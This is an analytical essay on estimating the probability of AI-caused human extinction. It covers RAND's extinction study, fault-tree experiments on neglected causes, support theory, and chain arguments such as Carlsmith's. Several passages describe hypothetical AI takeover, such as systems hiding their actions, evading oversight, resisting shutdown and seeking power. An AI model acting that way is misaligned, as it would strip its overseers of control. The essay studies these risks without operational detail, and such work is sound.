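People may also find a route and keep quiet. The most direct way to show that the danger is real would be to describe a route in convincing detail, but that would help anyone who wanted to follow it. Nielsen's 2023 notes list this as the first of three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it difficult to argue well about extinction from AI. Nielsen heard an AI investor complain that "doomers" never explain in detail how things will go wrong. He understands the frustration but thinks the vagueness is something to celebrate.

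His 2025 essay gives a real example. Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a way to build a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. McPhee published the remark, and at least two people went on to produce plausible designs. Authors who write about AI are cautious in the same way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls itself "deliberately non-operational", meaning that it leaves out any procedure for causing harm, so readers who need to see one to be convinced won't find it there.

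Secrecy has limits, though. Some scientists working towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary molecules, came to believe that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of many species. They explained the danger in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. People who discover a danger can evidently warn others, so d is not zero. Anyone can also appeal to secrecy, including someone who knows of no route. If someone says he knows one but can't reveal it, his claim should change your estimate very little unless people you trust have examined it.

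The second paradox is that a strong enough argument for a danger tends to prevent it. Nielsen imagines someone in about 1940 publishing a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, which would have made governments much less likely to build them. If people respond to every convincing route by closing it, few will remain at any given time. The lack of convincing routes is then reassuring, because they have been closed rather than kept secret.

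The third is that any route people can describe in detail does not need superhuman intelligence, so a search by humans would miss the routes that only a superintelligence could devise. Nielsen states this as true by definition, which is slightly too strong, because people can often follow a proof they could never have found, and they can describe plans they lack the speed, numbers or discipline to carry out. Still, the argument is a reason to think that d is very low for the most original routes.

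Nielsen stresses that all three hold whether the worries about AI are well founded or "total baloney", so they aren't evidence of danger. If secrecy and the limits of human imagination would keep a list of routes equally short in both cases, the short list has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Reasons to expect a search to succeed

A superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics, and Nielsen lists three barriers it would face. Some problems may be too hard even for it to think through. Some need resources. However clever physicists were, they had to build a vast and expensive machine to find the Higgs boson. Others need experiments, because many facts about the world are accidents of history. Even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, nobody could deduce that human bodies use DNA without examining one. A plan against humanity would depend on many facts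 of this kind, so it would probably involve laboratories, factories, deliveries and trial runs, which people know how to study.

Human defences also make the searcher's job easier, because people know their own defences and can check a proposed route against them. Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that people will control biological synthesis equipment, screen orders, call on police and intelligence agencies, and have AI to help them. But defences mainly affect whether a route would work, so anyone who has already lowered p because of them should not count them again by raising d. Nielsen doubts that institutions will keep up if abilities jump suddenly. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that RAND, an American research organisation, studied three emergency measures for stopping a rogue AI worldwide and found none reliable: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses,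 shutting down the internet, and using other AI against it.

People have also been looking for years. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) examined how the development of AI could lead to extinction, and argued that AI could pose that risk without reaching human level. Several independent searches that find nothing are stronger evidence than one. If the prior chance that a convincing route exists is 20%, and a search would find it half the time, one failed search lowers the chance to 11% and a second, independent failure lowers it to 6%. But if the second team looks only where the first one did, the figure stays at 11%. The searches so far probably overlap a good deal, since so much of the discussion returns to pathogens and loss of control.

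The search for a route to disaster is most thorough for existing systems, because people can test them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report said that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). For that, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. This is good evidence about today's systems but much weaker evidence about systems with those abilities, which the estimates of danger are mostly about.

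### RAND's search for a route

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the sceptical hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of society. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, without considering whether it would try.

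This method avoids part of the chess argument. A beginner can't foresee a grandmaster's moves, but he can work out that a lone king will never deliver checkmate. Similarly, the RAND team asked how many people would survive the worst case of nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate, whatever plan had led to it.

The RAND team thought that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. Vermeer says there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

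The team could not settle whether pathogens could cause human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle was that some communities would cut themselves off, so an AI would have to pursue them afterwards. The team concluded that "we cannot rule out the possibility" of extinction by this route, but did not call it likely.

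The biggest surprise was about the climate. Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But factories can make industrial quantities of greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

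The team concluded that extinction would not happen by accident. In each case, an AI would need to aim for extinction, control key physical systems, persuade people to help, hide what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it were dead. The team added that an attacker might combine methods, so that no single one had to kill everybody, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Vermeer thinks it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all.

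People who cite RAND as a failed search are therefore leaving out half of the result. A sceptical team found one method that would kill everyone if somebody carried it out, and another that they couldn't rule out. They did not find a convincing account of how an AI would get to the point of carrying out either one. The study should weaken doubts that any method could kill everybody, but it should also lower estimates that relied on nuclear war.

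The Existential Risk Observatory, which specialises in these dangers, objected in a reply titled *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that they were in effect trying to guess the thoughts of something much cleverer than themselves. Some readers defended RAND in the comments. One pointed out that a rogue AI would also have a limited set of tools, and another said the reply would have benefited from a concrete example. Neither side answers the other's point. RAND chose threats that people already commonly regard as existential, so its study was unlikely to detect unfamiliar ones. But we can't judge how likely a fourth method is just from the fact that there may be one.

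The Observatory also argues that an AI would not need to kill everyone, because conquerors seldom do. After German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. On this view, an AI could take control first and cause extinction later by any means it liked. One commenter called this moving the goalposts, which is fair, since the RAND team had chosen to study extinction. But RAND did not look for a permanent loss of control, which matters to anyone whose estimate includes that outcome. The Dutch example is weaker than it seems because the country was free again within five years, although foreign armies freed it and humanity as a whole has no outside allies.

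### Choosing a value for d

The reasons for a low d and for a high one mostly concern different kinds of route. People have examined methods that use known science and ordinary factories, but they can hardly examine methods that depend on undiscovered science or on tactics beyond human ability. So it is better to divide the prior between the two kinds than to use a single d for both.

Anna, for example, gave a 20% chance that a workable route exists. Suppose she split this evenly between routes within known science and routes beyond it, and that the search had a 90% chance of finding a route of the first kind and no chance of finding one of the second. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 contain a route within known science, 100 contain one beyond it, and 800 contain neither. The search finds 90 of the routes within known science. Of the 910 cases where it finds nothing, 110 contain a route, so her estimate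 falls from 20% to about 12%. Even a perfect search of known science would have lowered it only to about 11%.

If she had instead put 19 of her 20 percentage points on known science, the same failed search would lower her figure to about 3.5%. Two people who disagree about how much the lack of a route matters may well agree about how hard everyone has looked, but disagree about how much of the danger came from known science in the first place. The share given to routes beyond known science needs separate reasons, though people tend to give too little weight to possibilities that a list leaves out.

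Anna also has to ask when she formed her estimate. The p in the formula is the probability from *before* the search. If she settled on 20% last month, already knowing that nobody had published a route she found convincing, lowering the figure now for that reason would count the same evidence twice. Only a search that is new to her should change it. The AI researchers whose median answer was 10% gave it in December 2024, five months before RAND published its study. Those who were mainly worried about nuclear war therefore have a reason to lower their answers, but those who were mainly worried about losing control do not, because RAND never studied that.

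## Leave room for threats that are not on the list

Nearly all of Anna's final 12% came from routes that depend on undiscovered science, and she could not name any of them. Her estimate therefore depended mostly on how much probability she gave to a catch-all category she knew almost nothing about.

Someone who estimates the danger of AI by adding up only the routes on a list has set the catch-all to zero, which is right only if the list is complete. A group of AI researchers has called it difficult to anticipate every route to extreme harm. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) quote them in *Dark Speculation* and reply that it will be impossible.

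A person should check how he reached his estimate before adding anything to it for unlisted threats. If he added up the probabilities of particular routes to catastrophe, he needs to add a probability for the routes he didn't list. But if he asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by any means, and answered 10%, then the 10% already covers the unlisted routes, and adding more would count them twice. The AI Impacts question names no routes, so the answers to it should already allow for the ones nobody has thought of, though people may not allow enough for them.

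### The car that won't start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested how well people notice what a list leaves out. It used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches, to show why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. College students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch caused.

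Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions told everybody that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

The students who saw the full tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems" and a total of 39% to starting, ignition and mischief. Without those three branches, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, because it then covers them too, but the students who saw the shorter tree gave it only 14%. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures for both groups of students and for professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

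| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "All other problems" on the full tree | What it should have become | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the remaining branches. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43% among the students who still saw that branch.

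Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh. On the same shortened tree, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students moved only 16%. The groups were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

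In a second experiment by Fischhoff and colleagues, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start. This finding matters more for AI because it means a short list can make the whole danger look smaller, as well as distort how people divide it among the causes.

The students may not have made a mistake. They might have assumed that whoever drew the diagram knew about cars and had included the main causes, in which case a small catch-all would be sensible. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* by giving people cover stories that made the tree more or less credible. People had clear ideas about what a credible tree looks like, but these ideas caused none of the underestimation. They found that people judged by whatever causes came easily to mind, and that the named branches brought their own causes to mind. Ambiguity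 added to the underestimation. A corroded cable could belong to the battery or to the starting system, so someone who can see only the battery branch may put it there rather than under "all other problems".

These experiments have two weaknesses as a guide to AI. First, the researchers compared people's answers to the shortened trees with other people's answers to the full tree, not with a record of why cars really fail to start. The answers were inconsistent, but the students with the full tree may have been further from the truth. Second, the missing branches were familiar. Every mechanic knows about ignition faults and would have remembered them if asked, but nobody can remember a route to catastrophe that no one has conceived of. The experiments therefore measure how badly people neglect things they know. People may well neglect unknown things more, but no experiment of this design could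 measure how much more.

### How a long list inflates the estimate

The same habit of mind can make an estimate too high. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such results, which they called support theory, in 1994. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, written s, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is then:

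s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose we replace the description A with a list of its parts. The list covers the same possibilities, but it reminds people of some that the general description didn't, so the parts' combined support is usually greater than s(A). This raises the judged probability.

In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked people for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. On average, people gave 58% for natural causes. When others judged the parts separately, they gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. For unnatural causes, people gave 32% when they judged the category as a whole. The separate estimates were 32% for accidents, 10% for homicide and 11% for other unnatural causes, a total of 53%.

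A more detailed list does not always produce more accurate estimates. The public health figures that Slovic and colleagues reproduce allow a rough check. Disease accounted for about 92% of deaths from disease, accident, homicide and suicide. Dividing natural causes into parts raised people's estimate of their share from 58% to 73%, which was closer to the true figure, but dividing unnatural causes moved the estimate of their share further from the true figure of about 8%.

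Suppose that "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 in someone's mind and "it doesn't" has a support of 9, so he puts the risk at 10%. Then he reads a report that divides the catastrophe into a pathogen, a war, a seizure of power and several other routes, and their support adds up to 2. His estimate rises to 18% (2/11), though he may have learned nothing new. If a similarly detailed description of how things could go well then raised the support for that side from 9 to 13, his estimate would fall to 13% (2/15). Traders in a prediction market on why AI might turn out well face the same problem, since someone has to decide how finely to divide the good outcomes.

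Reluctance to give tiny probabilities adds to the effect. Someone who never assigns less than 1% to anything will give twenty mutually exclusive routes a total of at least 20%. Similarly, Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence shows. They describe how biologists who drew attention to the remote dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, soon regretted it, because the scarier the scenario, the more publicity it received.

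People who fear that estimates of AI danger are too high can therefore cite the same psychology as people who fear the estimates are too low. A reader can test his own estimate by writing down a total before he looks at any list, and then adding up his figures for the separate routes to catastrophe. If the sum is much higher, he should ask whether he learned of a new danger from the list or was only reminded of several he had already counted. He should also list the ways a catastrophe could fail to happen, in about the same detail.

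### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). Its analysts used fault trees to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of operation.

A fire that year at Browns Ferry in Alabama showed how such a calculation can go wrong. The reactor had five emergency cooling systems, but the electrical cables that controlled them ran close together, so the fire damaged all five. Suppose each system fails one time in a hundred. An analyst who treats them as independent will put the chance of all five failing together at one in ten billion. If a single fire can disable them all, the true chance is at least the chance of such a fire, which is much higher.

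In 1978 a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the Commission. It accepted that nobody can prove such a list is complete, and asked for reasonable assurance that the omissions were small. The committee was "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not say by how much, and it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low.

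Slovic and colleagues add that the ranges are suspect because the analysts set them by a method of judgement that makes people overconfident in experiments. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, the true value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time.

Then, in March 1979, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape. Slovic and colleagues blame poor training and the design of the control room for the operators' repeated misdiagnoses. Among other things, the operators cut back the emergency water supply when the core needed more.

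One accident is evidence against the figure of 1 in 20,000, though it can't prove the figure wrong. American power reactors had by then run for very roughly 500 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2.5%. If the true rate had been 1 in 1,000, the chance would have been about 39%. The accident therefore favours the higher rate by a likelihood ratio of about 16.

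The study had missed only part of this threat. It had considered valves that stick open, and had concluded that small leaks were a greater danger than the rupture of a large pipe. But its trees largely left out operators who take the wrong action because they misunderstand the situation. The study had also predicted that most core melts would harm few people outside the plant, which fits what happened.

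The catch-all entry in an engineer's list has to cover both new facts about the world and familiar faults that combine in unfamiliar ways. The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 revealed a new fact when it released far more energy than its designers had calculated. Familiar faults can surely combine in unfamiliar ways in AI too. A list might include a mistake in training, monitoring that misses it and a manager who ignores a warning, but omit the case where all three happen together because the same model trained the AI system, monitored it and advised the manager.

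### Counting past surprises

A record of past failures can show how much the lists have been missing. Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled, although engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure. Suppose they had, and the probabilities of all the causes they listed added up to 1 in 1,000. About 70% of the danger would then be unaccounted for, either because causes were missing or because the engineers had underrated the ones they named. Nobody can make this comparison for AI catastrophes, because there is no overall rate to compare with the list.

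A different method needs only a record of incidents sorted by kind. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a kind nobody has recorded before:

chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds recorded exactly once / total number of incidents

Suppose a register contains 40 AI incidents, and 6 of them are each the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 6/40, or 15%. To see why, pick one of the 40 at random and pretend it hasn't happened yet. If it is one of the six, none of the other 39 is of the same kind, so it would have been a surprise. The chance of picking one of the six is 15%, and this is a reasonable guide to the chance that the forty-first incident will be a surprise.

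The 15% figure estimates the chance that the next recorded incident will be of a kind not on the list. It doesn't measure how severe that incident will be, so it is not an estimate of the share of catastrophic danger that lies outside the list. The register also contains only incidents that someone survived to record. If it contains no catastrophes, the formula can't produce an estimate for them, because it would divide zero by zero.

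Even for ordinary incidents, the method assumes that the next one will come from the same source as the last 40. This may hold for a factory that runs the same machines every year, but AI companies keep releasing new systems with new abilities. The estimate also depends on how we sort incidents into kinds. If we sort the 40 incidents into "accident" and "misuse", with several of each, no kind occurs only once and the estimate is 0%. If we describe each incident so precisely that no two are alike, it is 100%. The estimate is useful for predicting how often an incident register with stable, sensible categories will need a new category, but we can't use it to set the size of the catch-all for human extinction.

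### Ord's figure and Dickens's trend

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, within a hundred years. He put the risk at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He also gave a separate estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity, so he considers them about as dangerous as engineered pandemics and far more dangerous than nuclear war.

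That figure doesn't belong in an estimate of AI risk. It covers dangers that people would create by some other means, perhaps with a technology that doesn't exist yet. Ord's 1 in 10 for AI already includes any unforeseen way that misaligned AI might destroy humanity's future. Adding the 1 in 30 to an estimate for AI would confuse the catch-all in a list of dangers to humanity with the catch-all in a list of routes that AI might take.

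Ord argues for a substantial figure mainly from history. If scientists in 1930 had listed the threats of the next hundred years, they would have missed most of the ones in his book. Physicists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938, and genetic engineering and serious discussion of AI came later. This is a good reason to think that lists of threats from technology are incomplete, but it doesn't support Ord's figure of 1 in 30 in particular. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong (2015) gave 0.1% for catastrophe from unknown consequences over a century, about a thirtieth of Ord's figure.

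Michael Dickens, who writes about threats to humanity's survival, thinks the unknown risks may be worse than most of the known ones. He starts from a pattern in Ord's estimates, which are lowest for long-standing natural dangers such as asteroids, higher for dangers that arose in the twentieth century, and highest for those that depend on future technology. If the trend continues, technologies nobody has thought of yet will bring still greater dangers. Some unknown dangers may also be possible already. People had nuclear weapons for almost forty years before anyone realised that a nuclear war might darken the sky and cause a nuclear winter.

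Dickens is no more than 50% confident in this argument, and he raises several objections to it. One is that newer dangers may look worse only because people know less about them. Someone who didn't know the record of asteroid impacts might think asteroids very likely to wipe us out, then lower that estimate on learning that humanity had survived 2,000 centuries of them. Engineered pandemics and AI might likewise look less dangerous once people understand them better. Dickens doesn't find this persuasive, because today's technology is unlike anything in most of human history. He takes more seriously the possibility that AI matters most because it could change who controls the future, which an unknown technology might not do. He also considers whether a full classification of dangers could show that nothing important is missing, but he gave up on writing one after about a dozen categories.

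The objection about unfamiliar dangers seems stronger to me than he allows.

The trend is made up of Ord's judgements, not counted catastrophes, so extending it mostly extends his opinions. A threat that nobody has named can turn out to be smaller than people feared, as well as larger. Nuclear winter moved from the catch-all to the list once researchers had described it, and the RAND team that examined it thought it would most likely leave survivors.

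### Two proposals for AI

Both 2025 proposals try to shrink the catch-all by searching more systematically. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to begin with the AI system instead of a list of famous disasters. They list what the system can do, what it knows about dangerous subjects and what it has access to. They trace how harm could spread through society from each of these, and also work backwards from possible harms to their causes. They place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their assumptions so that others can check them.

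An assessor who works in this way may notice that a system can write software and also has access to a power company's network, even if nobody has yet described a scenario that combines the two. The assessor could also draw on Slovic and colleagues' catalogue of what experts overlook, which includes people's reactions to safety measures. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but they encourage people to build on the flood plain, so the average yearly loss increases. For AI, the assessor could ask whether a filter that catches most errors would lead people to stop checking for the rest.

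Wisakanto and colleagues recommend repeated assessments and the ample buffer mentioned earlier to account for threats the search still misses. A buffer changes the risk band only if it pushes the estimate past the band's upper limit. If one band runs from 1% to 10%, raising an estimate from 7% to 8% leaves the risk in that band, while raising it to 12% moves it into the next.

Carpenter and colleagues divide events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that God alone knows. They want to use a process they call dark speculation to move events out of the last group. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimates how likely the catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. The organisers combine the answers into a new estimate of the overall risk, publish it and commission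 another story.

The model for this is a real exercise in which the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The exercise specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI equivalent, in which a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway.

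They hope to correct what they call the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened. Slovic and colleagues cite a study in which people living on flood plains treated recent floods as an upper limit on future losses. The process might also reduce exaggerated fears, since an underwriter may give a frightening story a low probability once someone has spelled out its steps.

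Support theory suggests that vivid details can make a story seem more likely by bringing evidence to mind. This is a good reason to keep the writers and the underwriters apart, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend. The opposite risk is taking a low estimate for one story as a low estimate for everything like it. A nerve agent attack on the New York subway on a particular morning is far less likely than a nerve agent attack somewhere.

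The process doesn't measure the events nobody has imagined, but the results of successive rounds would offer a clue. If the tenth round still turned up routes that added a lot to the total, the catch-all should stay large. If it added almost nothing, the catch-all could shrink, though by less if the same people had written all ten stories, since there might be threats they hadn't thought of.

### Choosing a figure

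Clara has built her estimate from a list. She gives 4% to AI escaping human control, 2% to an engineered pathogen and 1% to a war, and treats these as separate possibilities, so the listed routes come to 7%. If u is the share of the whole danger that lies outside her list, then:

total = listed routes / (1 − u)

| Share outside the list (u) | Clara's total |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7% |
| 15% | 8.2% |
| 30% | 10% |
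| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 35% |

The fault-tree results give some idea of how far off she might be. If she neglects the catch-all as badly as the mechanics did, setting u at 21.5% when it should be 44.1%, her total will be 8.9% when it should be 12.5%. Correcting for the students' errors would raise her total more, from 8.1% to 13.2% for one group and from 9.1% to 18% for the other. Correcting errors of this size would therefore increase her total by between about 40% and 100%.

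Those increases assume that her 7% is right. In the experiment, participants gave the named branches much of the share that belonged to the missing ones. If Clara did the same with her named routes, her total already includes part of the missing danger, and she should add less. If she had written down 10% for the total before making her list, she might keep the 10% and treat the other 3 points as the catch-all.

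To reach 35%, she would have to believe that four-fifths of the danger comes from routes not on her list. The experiments don't support a share that large, since they tested only how people neglect causes they already know. She would need an argument about AI itself, for example that a superintelligence would probably discover new science and that this science would probably include ways to kill everyone with few resources.

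## Leave room for safeguards that are not on the list

Clara has so far allowed only for threats she hasn't thought of. But her 4% estimate for AI escaping human control also depends on what might stop it, and she probably hasn't thought of all the safeguards either. If one she has overlooked would prevent an escape, 4% is too high.

Argument (b) is that something nobody has thought of may prevent the catastrophe. The best version of the argument is that a catastrophe needs several things to happen one after another, so an unforeseen obstacle to any of them is enough to stop it.

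### Four steps at 97%

The blogger titotal, who writes about AI risk, made this case in a comment on Lauro Langosco's *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (2023). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do whatever human minds can.) In titotal's account, catastrophe requires four steps: people must build highly intelligent AI, at least one system must rebel, it must defeat humanity, and it must then kill or enslave everyone. If each step is 97% likely, the chance of all four is about 89%. Someone who puts the danger at 90% must therefore be slightly more than 97% sure of every step, which leaves less than 3% at each for anything that might go unexpectedly well. titotal doubts that anyone has evidence that strong.

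Langosco replied that the calculation works only if the steps are independent, and that they aren't. titotal answered with the example of a triathlon. You might have a 95% chance of finishing the swim, a 96% chance of finishing the cycling if you finished the swim, and a 99% chance of finishing the run if you finished both. Multiplying these gives about a 90% chance of finishing the race. A fit person will find all three stages easier, but the figures already account for this because the cycling and running chances are conditional on finishing the earlier stages. Langosco accepted the correction.

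Suppose someone has worked through the four steps and allowed only for the obstacles he could name. For each step, he now adds a chance, o, that something he hasn't thought of will get in the way. His new estimate is the old one multiplied by (1 − o)⁴.

| Chance of an unlisted obstacle at each step | 90% becomes | 50% becomes | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83% | 46% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 73% | 41% | 8.1% |
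| 10% | 59% | 33% | 6.6% |
| 20% | 37% | 20% | 4.1% |

Every estimate in a row falls by the same proportion, but the high ones lose many more percentage points. The argument is therefore a serious problem for someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe, but a smaller one for someone who puts the chance at 10%. To bring 10% down to 1%, he would have to assume a 44% chance of an unlisted obstacle at every step. If his original figures already left room for surprises, he shouldn't subtract anything.

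Some optimism about these steps doesn't come from unknowns. titotal thinks the first step is the most likely of the four and the third, an AI victory, is "vastly unlikely". Langosco thinks almost the opposite. He expects that a rebellious system far more capable than humanity would almost certainly win, and his biggest doubt is whether people will build one in the next 30 years or so. If titotal is right about the third step, the danger is low regardless of what else people have overlooked.

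### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote out the best-known chain of this kind while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It says that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power.
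2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems of this kind that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
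6. That loss will amount to an existential catastrophe, as Ord defines it.

Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and reached an overall estimate of about 5%. In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen to over 10%.

The total is very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Six equal probabilities of about 61% produce a total of 5%, while six of about 68% produce 10%. Hardly anyone can tell 61% from 68% when judging a claim about the 2060s. Carlsmith calls his figure "highly-unstable" and says he mainly hopes to help people argue productively. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, similarly explains that he set out his reasoning to make discussion easier, not because he is confident his answer is right.

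Some obstacles would only postpone the catastrophe. If AI turns out to be harder to build than people expect, premise 1 may be false in 2070 and true in 2090. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that his readers would expect to live to see whether he was right, and he says his main arguments don't depend on the date. Such obstacles should count for much less in an estimate with no deadline, except where the delay gives people time to prepare.

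The chain also covers only one kind of catastrophe. Carlsmith says there are many other reasons to worry about AI, so even someone who accepts all his figures shouldn't take 5% as the total danger.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks nobody should estimate probabilities in this way. *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out his case, using a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver argued that Donald Trump had to pass through six stages to win the Republican nomination and had at most a 50% chance at each, which gave him less than a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages and prediction markets put his chances at 75%, whereas a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages would have given him only 25%.

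The probability that several things all happen is the product of their probabilities, provided that each probability assumes the earlier things have happened. But it is hard to imagine how much you would have changed your mind by the time they had. Silver knew the rule, yet he probably still pictured the Trump of August 2015 rather than a candidate who had just won four stages in a row.

Some stages may not be necessary, either. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but there wasn't one because Trump had won so many delegates. People also tend to pick middling probabilities for each stage, so a sceptic who wants a lower number can get it by adding stages. At 70% a stage, three stages give 34%, six give 12% and twelve give just over 1%.

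Yudkowsky concludes that the method is "doomed". Jeff Kaufman disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had cited Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) as an egregious example. Kaufman replies that he did make each figure conditional on the earlier ones, and that he looked for other paths to revival and found none that mattered. Companies often estimate how many people will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. He also points out that two supposed failures are too few to judge a method by. Silver may not even have been wrong to think Trump's nomination unlikely in 2015.

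Kaufman admits that his first version mistakenly included so many entries for "other" that it gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for reasons he hadn't named. Anyone who adds an unlisted obstacle to each step of an argument about AI can easily make the same mistake. Even a 20% allowance on each of Carlsmith's six premises gives a 74% chance that something unnamed prevents the catastrophe. It is safer to decide on the overall chance of an unlisted obstacle first and then divide it among the steps.

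Yudkowsky's criticism also applies to anyone who still uses Carlsmith's 5%. Suppose someone gave each of the six premises a probability of 61% in 2021 and now believes the first two have come true. Multiplying the remaining four gives about 14%. They should then ask whether their reasons for doubting the first two were also reasons for doubting the other four. If so, 14% is still too low.

### When survival needs the long list

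Nate Soares (2022), who also worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues the reverse in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He thinks only a narrow range of outcomes leads to survival, though he kept meeting people who thought he believed this about catastrophe. For humanity to survive, he says, at least one organisation must have enough time to build AGI safely without rivals forcing the pace. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody must leak the technology. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

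Unforeseen good luck helps much less if humanity's survival depends on many things all going right. If ten things must go right and each has an 80% chance, humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving. Unexpectedly solving one of the ten completely would raise this only to 13%. In titotal's chain, by contrast, a complete and lasting solution to any one step removes the danger.

Soares expects the objection that he has committed the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agrees that his requirements are correlated, since people competent enough to meet one will probably meet others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the chances of meeting each requirement, and adding more problems to the list can't push it below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. He doesn't think that chance is large, citing the American government's response to covid.

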